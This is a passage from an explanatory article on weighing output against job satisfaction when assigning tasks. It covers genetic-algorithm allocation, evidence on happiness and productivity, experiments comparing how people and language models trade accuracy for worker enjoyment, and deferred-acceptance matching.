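It then calculates the chance that an analyst will finish everything in the hours available. Suppose an analyst has eight hours and three tasks, which take four hours, two hours and one hour on average. With the variation in times that Duckworth and colleagues assume, the chance of finishing is about 88%. A second one-hour task lowers it to 50%, and a third to about 14%. This limits the extra work that fast workers are usually given, because the drop in the chance of finishing soon outweighs the gain from another task. Analysts take urgent tasks first, and the formula gives less weight to the chance of finishing the less urgent ones.

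The second part is the share of rewarding tasks. Duckworth and colleagues assume that finding a real error is more satisfying than chasing a false alarm, so they score each task by how likely it is to involve a real error and average these scores for each analyst. The assumption is reasonable, but nobody asked the analysts in the test whether it was true, and it may not hold when an analyst finds a serious error late in the day.

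The third part is preference. Analysts rate each type of task, and the model adjusts for those who generally rate generously or strictly. Duckworth and colleagues describe the result as an average weighted by time, but their formula counts each task equally. If an analyst spends six hours on a task scored 0.2 and half an hour on each of two tasks scored 0.8, the plain average is 0.6 and the time-weighted average is 0.29. Software using the plain average could fill most of someone's day with work they dislike and offset it with two short tasks they like.

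The model multiplies the three parts to get one score for each analyst, then multiplies the analysts' scores together. This is the Nash product again, with the business goal included in each analyst's score. The firm never has to state a weight for satisfaction, but the formula still implies one. Because the parts are multiplied, a 10% increase in preference offsets a fall of about 9% in the chance of finishing, whether or not the firm would accept that exchange.

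With 65 tasks and 10 analysts there are 10^65 possible allocations, so Duckworth and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. It works as follows:

1. The software creates 500 random allocations, each a list naming an analyst for every task.
2. It calculates the overall score of each allocation.
3. It keeps the best ones and combines pairs of good ones, taking the first part of the list from one and the rest from the other.
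4. It changes some entries at random, with more changes in poor allocations than in good ones.
5. It repeats this for 50 rounds and returns the best allocation it has found.

The search examines only a tiny fraction of the possible allocations and can't guarantee finding the best one, but it found better allocations than two simpler methods. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 rounds. Speed matters because a manager may want a new allocation at midday when someone goes home ill.

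### Seven orders of magnitude

Duckworth and colleagues tested the model on 65 tasks and 10 analysts, with slightly more work than the analysts had time for. They compared it with two simulated managers. One gave each task to whoever was fastest at that type until that person had no time left, and the other gave everyone about the same number of tasks. The genetic algorithm made it at least ten million times more likely that all ten analysts would finish.

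That number exaggerates the improvement because it comes from multiplying ten probabilities, one for each analyst. If each analyst had a 10% chance of finishing under the manager and a 50% chance under the algorithm, the chance that all ten finish would rise from one in ten billion to about one in a thousand. That is roughly a ten-million-fold increase, though each analyst's chance rose only fivefold. A fivefold increase is still large, but the firm would complete far fewer than five times as many tasks, because an analyst who misses only the last task counts as having failed. The average number of urgent tasks finished by the end of the day would be a more useful measure, but the article does not report it.

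The versions that also considered satisfaction still gave a higher chance of finishing than either simulated manager, so in this test the firm could improve jobs while maintaining current output. They also narrowed the gap between the analysts with the best and worst allocations, although a gap can also be narrow because everyone's work is equally dull.

The managers in the comparison were also easy to beat, because they counted tasks and ignored that one takes half an hour and another six hours. For privacy reasons, Duckworth and colleagues generated the published data from typical conditions at the company, including random efficiency scores. They generated the preference scores too. The test therefore shows that the method can find allocations with high scores, but not that an analyst who received one would be more satisfied or would finish more work than under a real supervisor.

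### Variety over days and weeks

Duckworth's model plans one batch of work at a time. It doesn't track whether an analyst has been doing the same type of task all month, which affects both boredom and output.

The most detailed evidence on this comes from a Japanese bank where software assigned the data entry for home loan applications. *Specialization and Variety in Repetitive Tasks* (Staats and Gino, 2012) analysed two and a half years of records from 111 workers. Each worker normally stayed at one stage, but the software moved people when work piled up elsewhere. A model based on these records predicts that someone who does a single type of task all day completes the hundredth task about 1.4% faster than someone who divides the day between four types. Over 10,000 tasks, or around 100 days, it predicts that the person with the varied work will be about 23% faster.

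Staats and Gino suggest keeping people on one task within a day and changing the task from day to day. The claims office would keep its separate queues but move the woman who checks forms to the phones on Tuesday. This is a partial answer at best, because she would gain variety but still wouldn't see a whole claim through. Variety may also help to keep staff. In an earlier working paper of the same title, Staats and Gino (2010) reported that workers with more varied tasks were more likely to stay.

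The 23% calls for caution because it is a prediction from observational data and because other researchers have questioned the data in some of Gino's other work. A project called Many Co-Authors now collects information from Gino's co-authors on where the data in all their joint papers came from. *A Matter of Balance*, a separate study that followed 88 people through 5,711 software maintenance tasks, found that specialising made them more productive, while too much variety could get in the way of learning. A rule that gives everyone as much variety as possible would probably give them too much.

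### Fatigue and learning

To account for fatigue, software has to lower a worker's expected output as the day goes on. In *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026) found that scheduling models almost always do this with a fixed limit or a population average, such as one fatigue curve for all workers. The published research they reviewed included no tested system that both uses live measurements of a worker's condition to allocate work and takes the worker's feedback.

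Parts of such a system exist. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes one method that estimates fatigue from brain activity and eye movements, then reassigns the work after each batch of jobs. Many office workers would refuse to wear the equipment. Another method in the same review needs no sensors. Each time a person turns down a task, the algorithm becomes less likely to offer it to them again. This is close to what a considerate supervisor does, and it gives workers some influence without a questionnaire. The method depends on people being able to refuse tasks without harming their prospects.

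Learning is harder to include because training reduces output now and its benefits come later. A model that plans only for today will therefore never schedule training. *Skill-Constrained Model Predictive Control for Resilient Manufacturing Supply Chains* (2026) lists many planning models that account for learning, forgetting and cross-training, including some in which training takes time away from production.

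Suppose a few weeks of practice raise Cem's output on task 2 from 6 to 7. Allocation 3-1-2 then produces 22, as much as the best allocation did before, with total satisfaction of 15 instead of 11. Software that maximised daily output from the start would have kept him on task 3, and the firm would never have learned this. The firm could avoid this by reserving some of each worker's week for tasks they are still learning, or by adding a bonus for practice to the objective.

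Practice doesn't always improve people's work, though. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that the accuracy of crowd workers, who do small online tasks for many different clients, stayed much the same over time. Those who stayed longer did more work, but it was no better. A firm that builds a learning curve into its software should check that its own staff follow it.

### What machine learning can and can't estimate

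The numbers for Ana, Ben and Cem were given, but a real firm has to estimate each worker's output on each task. Machine learning and ordinary statistics are most useful for making these estimates.

Counting what each person gets done is not enough, because some people have harder tasks. *It does not matter how hard you work* (Sheveleva, Jones and Harris, 2023) uses records of 2.64 million transactions by 540 people who unpacked deliveries in a British retailer's warehouse. The records cover about 26,000 products, of which each person handled around 1,000 on average. Because different people handled the same products, the effect of the worker can be separated from the effect of the task. A product is difficult if everyone slows down on it, but if one person is slower than others on the same products, the difference is probably due to the person.

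Differences between products explained over half of the variation in productivity, and differences between workers explained about 12%. An average worker was 4.6 times as productive on easy products as on difficult ones, while the most productive workers were only 1.9 times as productive as the least productive on the same work. Ranking these workers by units per hour would therefore mostly reflect which products they happened to get. If software has estimates of task difficulty, it can evaluate workers on comparable work and divide the hard tasks evenly, rather than just giving everyone the same number of tasks.

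A worker's average speed is of limited use, though, in deciding who does what. If Ana produced one unit more than Ben on every task, and two more than Cem, all six allocations would have the same output and the firm could assign the work purely by satisfaction. Allocation affects output only because people have different strengths. Sheveleva and colleagues found that their model fitted better when it allowed for some workers being good at particular products, so such strengths existed even in this simple job. Estimating them takes much more data than estimating an average, because the software needs several records for each combination of worker and task.

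Often those records don't exist. A new handler has no history, and an experienced one who has never judged damage has none for that task. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) calls this the cold start problem. Software that relies on past performance tends to make it worse, because it gives each task to people who already have good records and collects no data on anyone else. The survey also notes that commercial crowdsourcing platforms have made little use of the assignment methods researchers have developed.

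Quality is also harder to record than speed. *Task Recommendation in Crowdsourcing Based on Learning Preferences and Reliabilities* (2018) gives the example of workers who say whether an image contains a certain object. The platform can't tell whether they are right without already knowing the answer. Similarly, the claims office sees at once that a handler has closed a claim, but may not learn until months later that the handler undervalued the damage. Until then, the software would count a careless handler as a fast one and send that person more claims.

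Estimates from one group may not hold for another. Pereira and colleagues describe a test of wearable sensors on 43 factory workers in which models that predicted fatigue for one demographic group did much worse on others. The same could happen with predicted satisfaction. The firm also cannot learn from any amount of past data what Cem would say about task 2 after doing it three days a week for a year.

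## Deciding how much output to give up for satisfaction

Any rule that balances output against satisfaction needs a figure for what satisfaction is worth, such as the weight w in a weighted sum. Workers' ratings show which tasks they like, but not how much output a firm should give up to let them do those tasks. A firm can get very different figures depending on whether it works out what better jobs would earn it, asks its managers what they would give up, or asks workers what better jobs are worth to them.

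### When a better job pays for itself

Suppose each worker produces $100,000 a year, and a better-designed job would reduce that by 2%, or $2,000. Replacing someone who quits costs $30,000, including recruitment, training and the slower work of a beginner. The firm breaks even when

fall in yearly quits = lost output per worker / cost of replacing a worker

That is $2,000 / $30,000, so the share of staff who quit each year has to fall by 6.7 percentage points, for example from 20% to 13.3%. If workers also accept $600 less pay for the better job, the firm has $1,400 to recover, and the share has to fall by 4.7 points.

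The result depends heavily on the replacement cost:

| Cost of replacing a worker | Fall in quits needed | Fall needed if pay is $600 lower |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 40 points | 28 points |
| $15,000 | 13.3 points | 9.3 points |
| $30,000 | 6.7 points | 4.7 points |
| $60,000 | 3.3 points | 2.3 points |

A firm that can train a replacement in a morning probably won't recover the $2,000 through lower turnover. A firm where only 5% of staff quit each year won't either, because its quit rate can't fall by 6.7 percentage points.

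The $2,000 should count only money the firm actually loses. If the claims office receives 50 claims a day and can close 56, handlers who work 2% more slowly still close every claim, and the redesign costs almost nothing. If there is a backlog, the office closes about one fewer claim a day.

A redesign that pays for itself may not look like a success. In an office of eight, a fall of 6.7 points means about one fewer resignation every two years. Chance could easily hide a difference that small, so the firm would need records from many similar offices to detect it.

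Humphrey and colleagues found that whether workers want to quit depends much more on their coworkers than on variety or autonomy, so a firm that only makes the work more varied may see little change in turnover.

The same arithmetic gives a weight for satisfaction in the allocation formula. If one more point of satisfaction on a ten-point scale reduced the yearly quit rate by two percentage points, it would save the firm $600 per worker each year. A firm that cared only about profit, and gained nothing else from satisfaction, would give up at most $600 of output per worker each year for that point.

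### Whether happier workers produce more

Happier workers might also get more done, which could reduce the 2% loss or even turn it into a gain. In *Happiness and Productivity*, Oswald, Proto and Sgroi (2015) tested this in three randomised laboratory experiments that paid people for each correct sum. They tried to improve some participants' mood, then compared their output with the others'. According to the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, the work involved more than 700 people, and the researchers used a ten-minute comedy clip or free drinks. The University of Warwick, where the researchers worked, also mentions chocolate and fruit.

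The happier participants were about 12% more productive. In a 2009 version of the paper, Oswald and colleagues reported that the quality of each piece of work did not change. In a fourth study, people who had had a bereavement or serious illness in the family were less happy and less productive. That result is weaker evidence that happiness affects productivity, because such events can reduce output in other ways, such as lost sleep.

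*Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* (Bellet, De Neve and Ward, 2022) provides the best evidence from a real workplace. The researchers asked telephone sales staff at a large telecommunications company how happy they were each week and matched the answers to sales records. Happy workers might sell more, but good sales also make people happy, so the researchers used the weather workers could see from inside the building, which changed their mood but didn't depend on sales. Comparing workers who could see more of the weather with those who could see less helps separate its effect on their mood from any effect it has on customers.

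The Wellbeing Research Centre at Oxford reports that the study followed 1,793 workers at British Telecom for six months. A one-point increase in happiness, on a scale from 0 to 10, raised weekly sales by 12%. Bellet and colleagues found that this was mostly because happier workers turned more of their calls into sales. The laboratory's 12% matches this figure by coincidence, since it is the whole effect of a clip or a snack rather than the effect of each point of happiness.

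If the call-centre result applied to the worker who produces $100,000, one point of happiness would be worth $12,000 a year. A gain of a sixth of a point would cover the 2% loss even if no fewer workers quit. Higher productivity would then be by far the largest part of the business case.

A firm shouldn't rely on happier workers producing more. Job satisfaction can last for years, unlike the lift in mood from a sunny afternoon. The British factory where workers ran their own groups had a lasting rise in satisfaction but no rise in productivity. The kind of work also matters, since a cheerful voice helps to sell a phone contract but may not help much with checking forms. The laboratory task was closer to clerical work, but the experiments can't show whether the benefit would last through a year on the job.

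The firm also risks counting the gain twice. If it tried the new jobs and measured a 2% fall in output, that figure already includes any extra effort from happier staff. The firm should add a separate gain only if the 2% is an engineer's estimate that assumes people work equally hard in either job.

### Lower pay for better work

The $600 in the break-even sum is a compensating differential, the extra pay workers need to accept a less pleasant job or the pay they give up for a more pleasant one. Economists can estimate it by offering people a choice between jobs with different pay and conditions.

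In *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (2017), Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais measured how much pay job applicants at an American call centre would give up for working arrangements they preferred. Applicants chose between a standard office job and an alternative, and the researchers randomly varied the difference in pay. The average applicant would give up 20% of their wages to avoid a schedule that the employer could set at short notice, and 8% for the option of working from home.

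Given the figure for schedules, a firm whose software draws up rotas at the last minute may have to pay more to fill those jobs. The extra pay could exceed what the firm gains from matching staff closely to demand.

Averages can mislead here, however, because most of the applicants would not give up any pay for flexible hours, while a minority would give up a lot. A firm with a few flexible jobs could fill them from that minority at lower pay, but it couldn't expect the same saving if it made every job flexible.

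Neither figure measures how much workers value variety or handling a whole claim. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) comes closer. It studied biologists who had received several job offers and compared the offers made to each person, because better scientists may get better offers of every kind. Employers that let scientists take part in research and publish it tended to offer lower pay. Some people therefore seem to accept less money for work they find more interesting, though biologists with several offers have much more choice than most claims handlers.

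Against these estimates, $600 looks modest, at 1.2% of a $50,000 salary. It's easier to save on new staff than on existing ones, who are unlikely to welcome a pay cut even if their jobs improve. The saving would probably come from hiring at slightly lower pay or from smaller rises over several years.

The firm can't assume it will get both the full saving on pay and the full fall in quits. If a handler values the redesign at $600 a year and the firm cuts her pay by $600, she is no better off and has no new reason to stay. The 4.7-point figure therefore applies only if workers value the redesign at well over $600.

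Some workers also give their employer extra unpaid time on tasks they enjoy. A handler who likes judging damage might take a difficult file home. *But I Like Doing This!* (Gans, 2026) compares hourly contracts that pay for a complete set of tasks with contracts that pay for a minimum time on each task and let workers add more. If both contracts lead to the same mix of work, the total wage bill is the same, so the unpaid time doesn't save the employer money.

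Gans also shows that enjoyment can give a firm a reason to automate. A firm that pays for minimum times can't stop the handler from spending 40 minutes on a judgment when it wants 30. It may automate the judging partly to limit the time she spends on it, even though she enjoys that task most. The firm can avoid this problem by paying a salary for an agreed set of tasks with agreed times, which is much cheaper.

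### What managers would give up

A firm could instead rely on its managers' judgment. In two experiments published in November 2026, Collins and colleagues measured how people make this tradeoff by asking US participants recruited online to assign projects to a person or an AI.

Participants saw two numbers for each project. The first was the difference in expected accuracy between the person and the AI, which ranged from −35 to 35 points in steps of five. The second was how much more or less the person would enjoy the project than their usual task, from −100 to 100 in steps of ten. The first experiment had 200 participants, who each made 63 choices, so 40 people judged each of the 315 combinations.

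The researchers fitted a logistic model to the choices:

chance of choosing the person = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × accuracy difference + c × enjoyment))

Here a is any general preference for people or for the AI, b is the weight on accuracy, and c is the weight on enjoyment. The estimates were about 0.09 for b and 0.03 for c, both clearly above zero. Dividing b by c gives the exchange rate, the number of points of worker enjoyment that a decision-maker treats as equal to one point of accuracy. Before rounding, it was 3.46 (95% confidence interval 3.11 to 3.87).

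The exchange rate is 3.46 points of enjoyment per point of accuracy. If the AI's accuracy advantage grew by 10 points, the person would have to enjoy the project about 35 points more to have the same chance of getting it. Even the maximum enjoyment of 100 offsets only about 29 points of accuracy. At a higher exchange rate, enjoyment would count for less.

Participants cared more about sparing someone an unpleasant project than about giving someone a pleasant one. The exchange rate was 3.01 points of enjoyment per point of accuracy for projects the worker would enjoy less than their usual task, and 4.05 for projects they would enjoy more. Adding up satisfaction scores gives lost and gained enjoyment equal weight, so a firm that agrees with these participants would need to give extra weight to scores below some neutral level.

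The second experiment had 600 new participants and described each project as low, medium or high stakes. Enjoyment counted for less as the stakes rose:

| Stakes | Exchange rate | 95% confidence interval | Enjoyment needed to offset 10 points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.96 | 2.77 to 3.16 | 30 |
| Medium | 4.03 | 3.78 to 4.30 | 40 |
| High | 6.11 | 5.66 to 6.61 | 61 |

As stakes rose from low to medium, participants put more weight on accuracy and about the same weight on enjoyment. At high stakes, they also put clearly less weight on enjoyment. Their extra concern about dislike was clear at medium and high stakes but not at low stakes, perhaps because they were already willing to let people do low-stakes work they enjoyed.

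These results suggest that the weight given to satisfaction should vary by task. A claims office might give it a lot of weight when assigning routine letters and less when a mistake could leave a family homeless. But whoever decides which tasks are high-stakes then has a lot of influence over how pleasant the work is. A manager who labels every claim high-stakes could halve the weight on satisfaction without telling anyone.

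The choices were hypothetical, so no project went wrong because a participant had picked the less accurate worker, and nobody had to do a task they disliked. Real managers might care more about enjoyment, because they know their workers and have to deal with resignations, or less if their bonus depends on accuracy. Collins and colleagues point out that, unlike the participants, real managers could also adjust pay to make up for unpleasant work. They present the results as a description of how people choose and do not recommend a particular balance.

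The 3.46 also depends on the scales. A score of 100 meant "much more enjoyable than the baseline task", so a firm that asks workers for ratings out of 10 can't use the number directly. It could copy the method by having each manager make a few dozen choices between realistic assignments from their own office, using the workers' rating scale, and then fitting the same model. If the workers did the exercise too, the firm would learn how far the two groups disagree before it set any weight.

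### Language models as managers

Some firms may leave these choices to a language model. Collins and colleagues gave the same projects to 21 models from seven families, with almost the same instructions, and asked for each decision 40 times. Most models gave up some accuracy for enjoyment, so a firm can't assume that a model will base its choices only on performance.

The models varied widely, even within one family. In the experiment without stated stakes, 13 of the 21 had an exchange rate clearly different from people's. Eight of those had higher rates than people, from about 4 to 25, meaning it took more enjoyment to offset a point of accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 usually picked the more accurate worker and gave little weight to enjoyment. Grok 4.20, from xAI, mostly gave people the projects they were both better at and enjoyed. Eighteen models weighted liking and disliking differently, but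 six of them gave more weight to liking, while people gave more to disliking.

The stakes also affected most models' choices more than people's. The median gap between the high-stakes and low-stakes exchange rates was 18.1 for the models and 3.2 for people. Compared with people, 17 models gave enjoyment more weight at low stakes, and 19 gave it less at high stakes. Five models never chose the less accurate worker on a high-stakes project, however much the person would have liked or hated the work.

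A firm that asks a language model to assign work without stating how much weight to give satisfaction will therefore get whatever weight the model uses. Upgrading the model could change everyone's tasks without any change in policy. It is safer to write the weight into the allocation formula and use the language model, if at all, only for things like estimating how long a task will take. A firm that still wants the model to decide can compare each new version with the old one on a fixed set of test cases before upgrading.

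Researchers could count the reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model produces while working out its answer, for ten of the models. All ten used more when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted, but nine used fewer at high stakes than at low stakes. The high-stakes cases may have been easier to decide because the models had largely stopped taking the worker into account.

### When a capable machine makes work less meaningful

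When workers bear a loss without quitting or complaining, it can fail to show up in profit and managers can overlook it. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans 2026) models one such loss. It assumes that workers value both producing something useful and making a difference through their own performance. A claims handler who judges a claim well helps the customer, and she may take pride in knowing that the customer would have got a worse answer without her. Once software can judge the claim just as well, the customer would get a good answer without her. In the model, this makes her work less meaningful even if the firm never uses the software.

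To see who pays for this, suppose the handler earns $50,000 a year and values the feeling that the result depends on her at another $3,000 a year. Capable software then comes on the market and halves that value to $1,500.

If wages adjust fully, the firm has to offer $51,500 to fill the job, because people who would have taken it for $50,000 can now do better elsewhere. The firm bears the whole loss, so a profit calculation would include it, and the firm would have a reason to protect whatever meaning the work still has.

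An existing contract often fixes the wage. The handler then bears the loss herself, up to the amount by which her job was better than her next best option, which economists call her rent. If her rent was $1,000, she bears $1,000 of the loss, and the firm has to pay her $500 more to keep her. If it was $2,000, she bears the whole $1,500 and stays without demanding higher pay, so the loss doesn't appear in the firm's accounts.

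A profit calculation is therefore most likely to leave out the losses of workers who have good jobs and few alternatives. An experienced handler in a small town may have a job much better than her next best option, because no other employer nearby needs what she knows.

The same loss can make automation more likely. Suppose the software would cost $50,700 a year to run in the handler's place. The firm would keep her at a wage of $50,000 but buy the software at $51,500, even though the software is no cheaper or better. A developer that sells access could charge just under $51,500 and make a profit of almost $800. But the firm now pays nearly $1,500 more than it did before anyone invented the software. Even if the handler finds another job exactly as good as her old one, the firm loses $700 more than the developer gains. In Gans's model, an invention can therefore be profitable and still leave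 people worse off overall.

Developers may also have a reason to automate meaningful work. People accept lower pay for a meaningful task, which normally makes it harder for a machine to compete on cost. But if the machine takes away the meaning, people no longer have that reason to accept less. Similarly, a firm could lose the $600 it saves by offering better jobs once software can do the most interesting part of them.

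In another summary of the model, Gans separates a machine's technical quality from how visible its abilities are to workers. Better quality raises output, while greater visibility only makes human work seem less valuable. A developer can therefore gain by demonstrating a machine in public before licensing it. Workers at firms that never license the machine also see the demonstration, and neither the developer nor the firms that license it take the resulting loss into account.

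The model shows that this can happen, but not how large the effect is. Some people lose little satisfaction when a machine can do what they do. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, and people still care about playing well. But chess players know that the game would not happen without them, while an insurance claim would still get paid without the claims handler. The effect is probably strongest where workers mainly want the customer to get a good result and weakest where they enjoy the activity itself.

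Satisfaction ratings can become outdated once a firm has software that can do the task. The adviser who rated drafting reports at 8 out of 10 may have done so before the firm had software that drafts them. If the firm then leaves the drafting to the adviser only for job satisfaction, and the adviser knows it, the adviser may enjoy it less. The firm could be giving up output to preserve enjoyment that the task no longer provides. It should ask staff to rate their tasks again after they have seen what the software can do. It may also find that people prefer tasks where they improve on the software's result to tasks that the firm has saved for them out of kindness.

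### Who would stop working if paid to

When wages adjust fully in Gans's model, enough extra money makes up for the lost meaning. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) offers some evidence on how far money can do this. Julian Jacobs, a researcher at Oxford and Google DeepMind, designed a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Workers reported how large a guaranteed income, as a share of their current salary, would persuade them to leave their job.

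Most workers would leave their jobs if offered their full salary to do so, but 20% would stay even if offered 120% of it. That share varied little with income, at 21% for low earners, 18% for middle earners and 22% for high earners. It was 21% among white-collar workers and 17% among blue-collar workers. So a firm has no good reason to assume that only its professional staff care about more than money.

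Jacobs also sorted workers by what mainly motivates them. A third were intrinsic workers, who value purpose, learning or contributing to society, and 26% were transactional workers, who value pay and benefits. Another 23% were motivated mainly by the people they work with, and 17% by recognition and prestige. These shares were similar across incomes and occupations.

The typical intrinsic worker would leave for 80% of their salary, and the typical transactional worker for 70%. This gap may overstate the difference, because the survey used ten-point steps. After adjusting for income, occupation, country and other characteristics, intrinsic workers wanted only about two percentage points more on average. Nearly a quarter of the intrinsic group refused to leave at 120%, and accounting for everyone who refused at that level raised the difference to five or six points.

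Most people can therefore put a price on leaving their job, and what motivates them doesn't change that price much. A minority can't, at least within the range the survey offered. Similarly, many of the call-centre applicants would give up no pay for flexible hours, while a few would give up a lot. In both cases, a firm that used the average would give satisfaction too much weight for most of its workers and much too little for some.

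The survey measures the value of having a job better than the value of its tasks. Someone might refuse 120% because they would miss their colleagues, but not mind whether they spend the day on forms or on the phone. Someone else might gladly stop working for 70% but, as long as they have to work, care a great deal about having some say over the order in which they handle claims. The choices were also hypothetical, and people may not know how they would feel after a year without work.

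### Paying people more instead

If most workers would accept a less satisfying job for enough extra pay, a firm could keep the more productive jobs and share the extra output with the workers. Suppose a redesign costs $2,000 per worker and a handler values it at $1,200. The firm could leave the job alone and pay her $1,500 more. She would be $300 better off than with the redesign, and the firm would save $500. If she values the redesign at $3,000, the firm should redesign the job, because she could give up $2,500 in pay for it and both sides would still gain. On this view, the firm should give satisfaction the weight it is worth to the worker in money.

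This is a strong argument, especially where workers want different things. Extra pay is useful to almost everyone, but a more varied day would bother someone who likes the quiet of checking forms. Susskind (2023), in *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, similarly notes that the link between work and meaning varies greatly between workers. Pay is also easy to verify. A handler can see whether the $1,500 has arrived, whereas several of the redesign projects in Knight and Parker's review promised more control that managers never handed over.

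Tax weakens the argument a little. If the handler pays 30% tax on a $1,000 rise, she keeps $700. She would prefer an improvement to her job that costs the firm the same $1,000 and is worth $800 to her, because she pays no tax on more interesting work.

A more serious difficulty is that some of the harm comes later. A handler who accepts $1,500 to check forms all day may not realise that after three years she will have forgotten how to judge damage. If the firm then automates the checking, she will have fewer skills to offer a new employer than when she started. A fair payment would have to cover the lower pay she can expect in her next job, and neither she nor the firm is likely to estimate that well.

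Extra pay also makes up for less satisfying work better when people have agreed to the exchange. Gabriel (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, reviews research on people without paid work, including the unemployed, retirees and lottery winners. Their wellbeing depends partly on whether they chose to stop working and whether they get what work provides from other sources, such as volunteering or hobbies. Changing tasks is much less drastic than leaving work, but having a choice may still matter to a lesser degree. A handler who picks the queue job for the extra pay will probably feel better about it than one whose firm moves her there without asking and adds $1,500 to her salary.

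A firm that rejects a more satisfying job design because workers would be better off with extra money should be able to show that it raised their pay instead. The argument is often a good reason to pay workers more, but it doesn't justify keeping the less satisfying jobs if the firm also keeps the gains from the extra output. Where workers have few other employers to choose from, competition won't force the firm to share those gains.

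The claims office could settle part of the question by letting each handler choose between the varied job and the queue job, with the queue job paying $1,500 more. If seven of the eight chose the queue job, the office would learn that the redesign was worth less than $1,500 to most of them. If only two did, it could keep both jobs, or raise the premium until enough people volunteered for the queues. The premium at which they volunteer is a better estimate of the weight to put on satisfaction than a survey answer, because the handlers have to do the job they choose.

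## Letting workers rank or choose their tasks

A handler who picks the queue job for $1,500 more makes one big choice. A firm can also give its staff smaller, more frequent choices, such as ranking next month's roles or picking their next claim from a list. Staff are then more likely to get tasks they like, and they may work better because they had a choice. A firm that already knew what its staff liked could assign them those tasks itself, but it would miss any improvement that comes from having a choice.

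### A liked task and a chosen task

*The effect of task (mis)matching and self-selection on intrinsic motivation and performance* (Freyer, Radbruch and colleagues, 2025) used an online experiment to separate the benefit of choosing a task from the benefit of getting the preferred one. *Task Autonomy and Motivation* (Freyer, Radbruch and Schaube, 2020) had set out the design in advance. The tasks were copying student numbers from German statistical yearbooks and assessing tweets about Germany's limit on government debt. Everyone first said which task they preferred. The researchers then let some people choose, gave others the task they preferred and gave the rest the task they didn't. Everyone received a flat €5 and could stop at any time after ten minutes, so nobody earned more by doing more.

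People who chose their task or were assigned the one they preferred produced more than people assigned the other task. The gain was about 0.25 to 0.42 standard deviations, which means a typical person with their preferred task would outperform about 60% to 66% of those with the other one. People who chose their task also did better than people who were assigned their preferred one, so the results support a benefit from choosing as well as from getting a preferred task.

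The evidence that choosing helps is less secure. In an earlier conference summary, Freyer and colleagues put the gain at 33% to 43% and gave less weight to whether people had chosen the task themselves. Part of the gain also came from people working longer, which a handler with a seven-hour day can't do.

In the experiment in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), most participants valued making a choice for its own sake, but a significant minority were averse to it. A firm could let workers who would rather not choose leave the ranking blank and take whatever tasks the software assigns.

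### Deferred acceptance with three workers

Deferred acceptance is a matching procedure that uses both sides' rankings and leaves no pair who would both prefer each other to the matches they got. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published it in 1962, and a version of it matches American doctors to hospitals.

Ana, Ben and Cem can use it to share out their three tasks. Ana likes task 1 best, then task 3, then task 2. Ben and Cem both like task 2 best, then task 1, then task 3. For each task, the software ranks the workers by output, which puts Ana first, Ben second and Cem last every time. The procedure then runs as follows:

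1. Everyone asks for their favourite task. Ana asks for task 1, and the software holds it for her. Ben and Cem both ask for task 2. Ben would produce 7 and Cem 6, so the software holds the task for Ben and refuses Cem.
2. Cem asks for his second choice, task 1. He would produce 6 and Ana would produce 10, so the software refuses him again.
3. Cem asks for task 3, which nobody else wants. Everyone now has a task, and the software makes the holds final.

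The result is 1-2-3, with an output of 21. Adding or multiplying the satisfaction scores selected the same allocation. Cem would rather have either of the other tasks, but the people who have them are better at them. The allocation with the highest output, 2-1-3, fails this test because it gives task 1 to Ben, although Ana wants it more than her own task and would produce more on it than he does.

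Honest ranking is the workers' best strategy because the holds are provisional. Suppose Ana wanted task 2 most, and Cem asked for task 1 first to avoid the competition. If each task went permanently to the best person who asked in the first round, Ben would lose task 2 to Ana, find that Cem already had task 1, and regret having asked for his favourite first. With deferred acceptance, Ben can still ask for task 1, and the software takes it back from Cem because Ben is more productive there. Ben therefore loses nothing by ranking honestly, and asking for task 1 first doesn't help Cem.

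Deferred acceptance also gives workers no reason to hide what they are good at, because being good at a task they dislike never keeps them from getting one they prefer. Under a rule that maximises output, by contrast, Ana could escape task 2 by doing it slowly. If her output on it fell from 9 to 7, the software would move her to a task she likes more.

The guarantee of honesty covers only the side that does the asking. If managers rank the workers, a manager can sometimes gain by misreporting.

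### What rankings cost a software company

For Ana, Ben and Cem, deferred acceptance reduces output by only one unit. A real firm may lose much more output if its staff want very different jobs from the ones it would choose for them. Cowgill, Davis and colleagues (2024) examine this in *Stable Matching on the Job?*, later published in *Management Science*, using a model and records from a Fortune 500 software company.

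In the model, the head of a firm can choose every match or let workers and managers rank each other. The head knows how productive each worker would be in each job, but not who would like it. Anyone whose match is worse than their outside options quits, and the job then produces nothing. The firm can't adjust pay to suit the match. If people's preferences have nothing to do with productivity, the firm should choose the matches itself when

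output of the best allocation / output of an average allocation > retention with rankings / retention when the firm chooses

Suppose the best allocation produces 10% more than an average one, and 80% of workers stay when the firm chooses their tasks. Letting workers rank their tasks is then worthwhile only if more than 88% of them stay.

Letting workers rank jobs suits a firm whose workers are about equally productive in every job or have good offers elsewhere. It also suits a firm that can't tell who would be good at what. It does little for retention when all the workers want the same jobs, because somebody still has to take the others.

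The software company used to leave people on a team indefinitely. It then gave each assignment a fixed term, averaging about a year, after which the worker entered an internal market. Cowgill and colleagues studied 318 workers and 517 managers who ranked each other in this market. The company matched them by deferred acceptance, with the workers proposing.

Executives worried that people would choose matches that were bad for the business, so the company's analysts developed a score for match quality, an estimate of how productive a worker would be in a given role. They used workers' skills and experience and the requirements of each job to predict results such as sales, bug-free code, customer satisfaction and performance reviews. They used feedback from senior executives to decide how much each result should count, and adjusted parts of the score by hand.

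Cowgill and colleagues used this score to compare the actual procedure with other matches the company could have made. Random matches within each job category scored 0.60 on average. Deferred acceptance scored 0.63, about 5% better than random, and the matches that maximised the score reached 0.80, or 33% better. But workers and managers ranked the matches from deferred acceptance about 38 percentiles higher, on average, than the firm's preferred ones, which they liked about as much as random matches.

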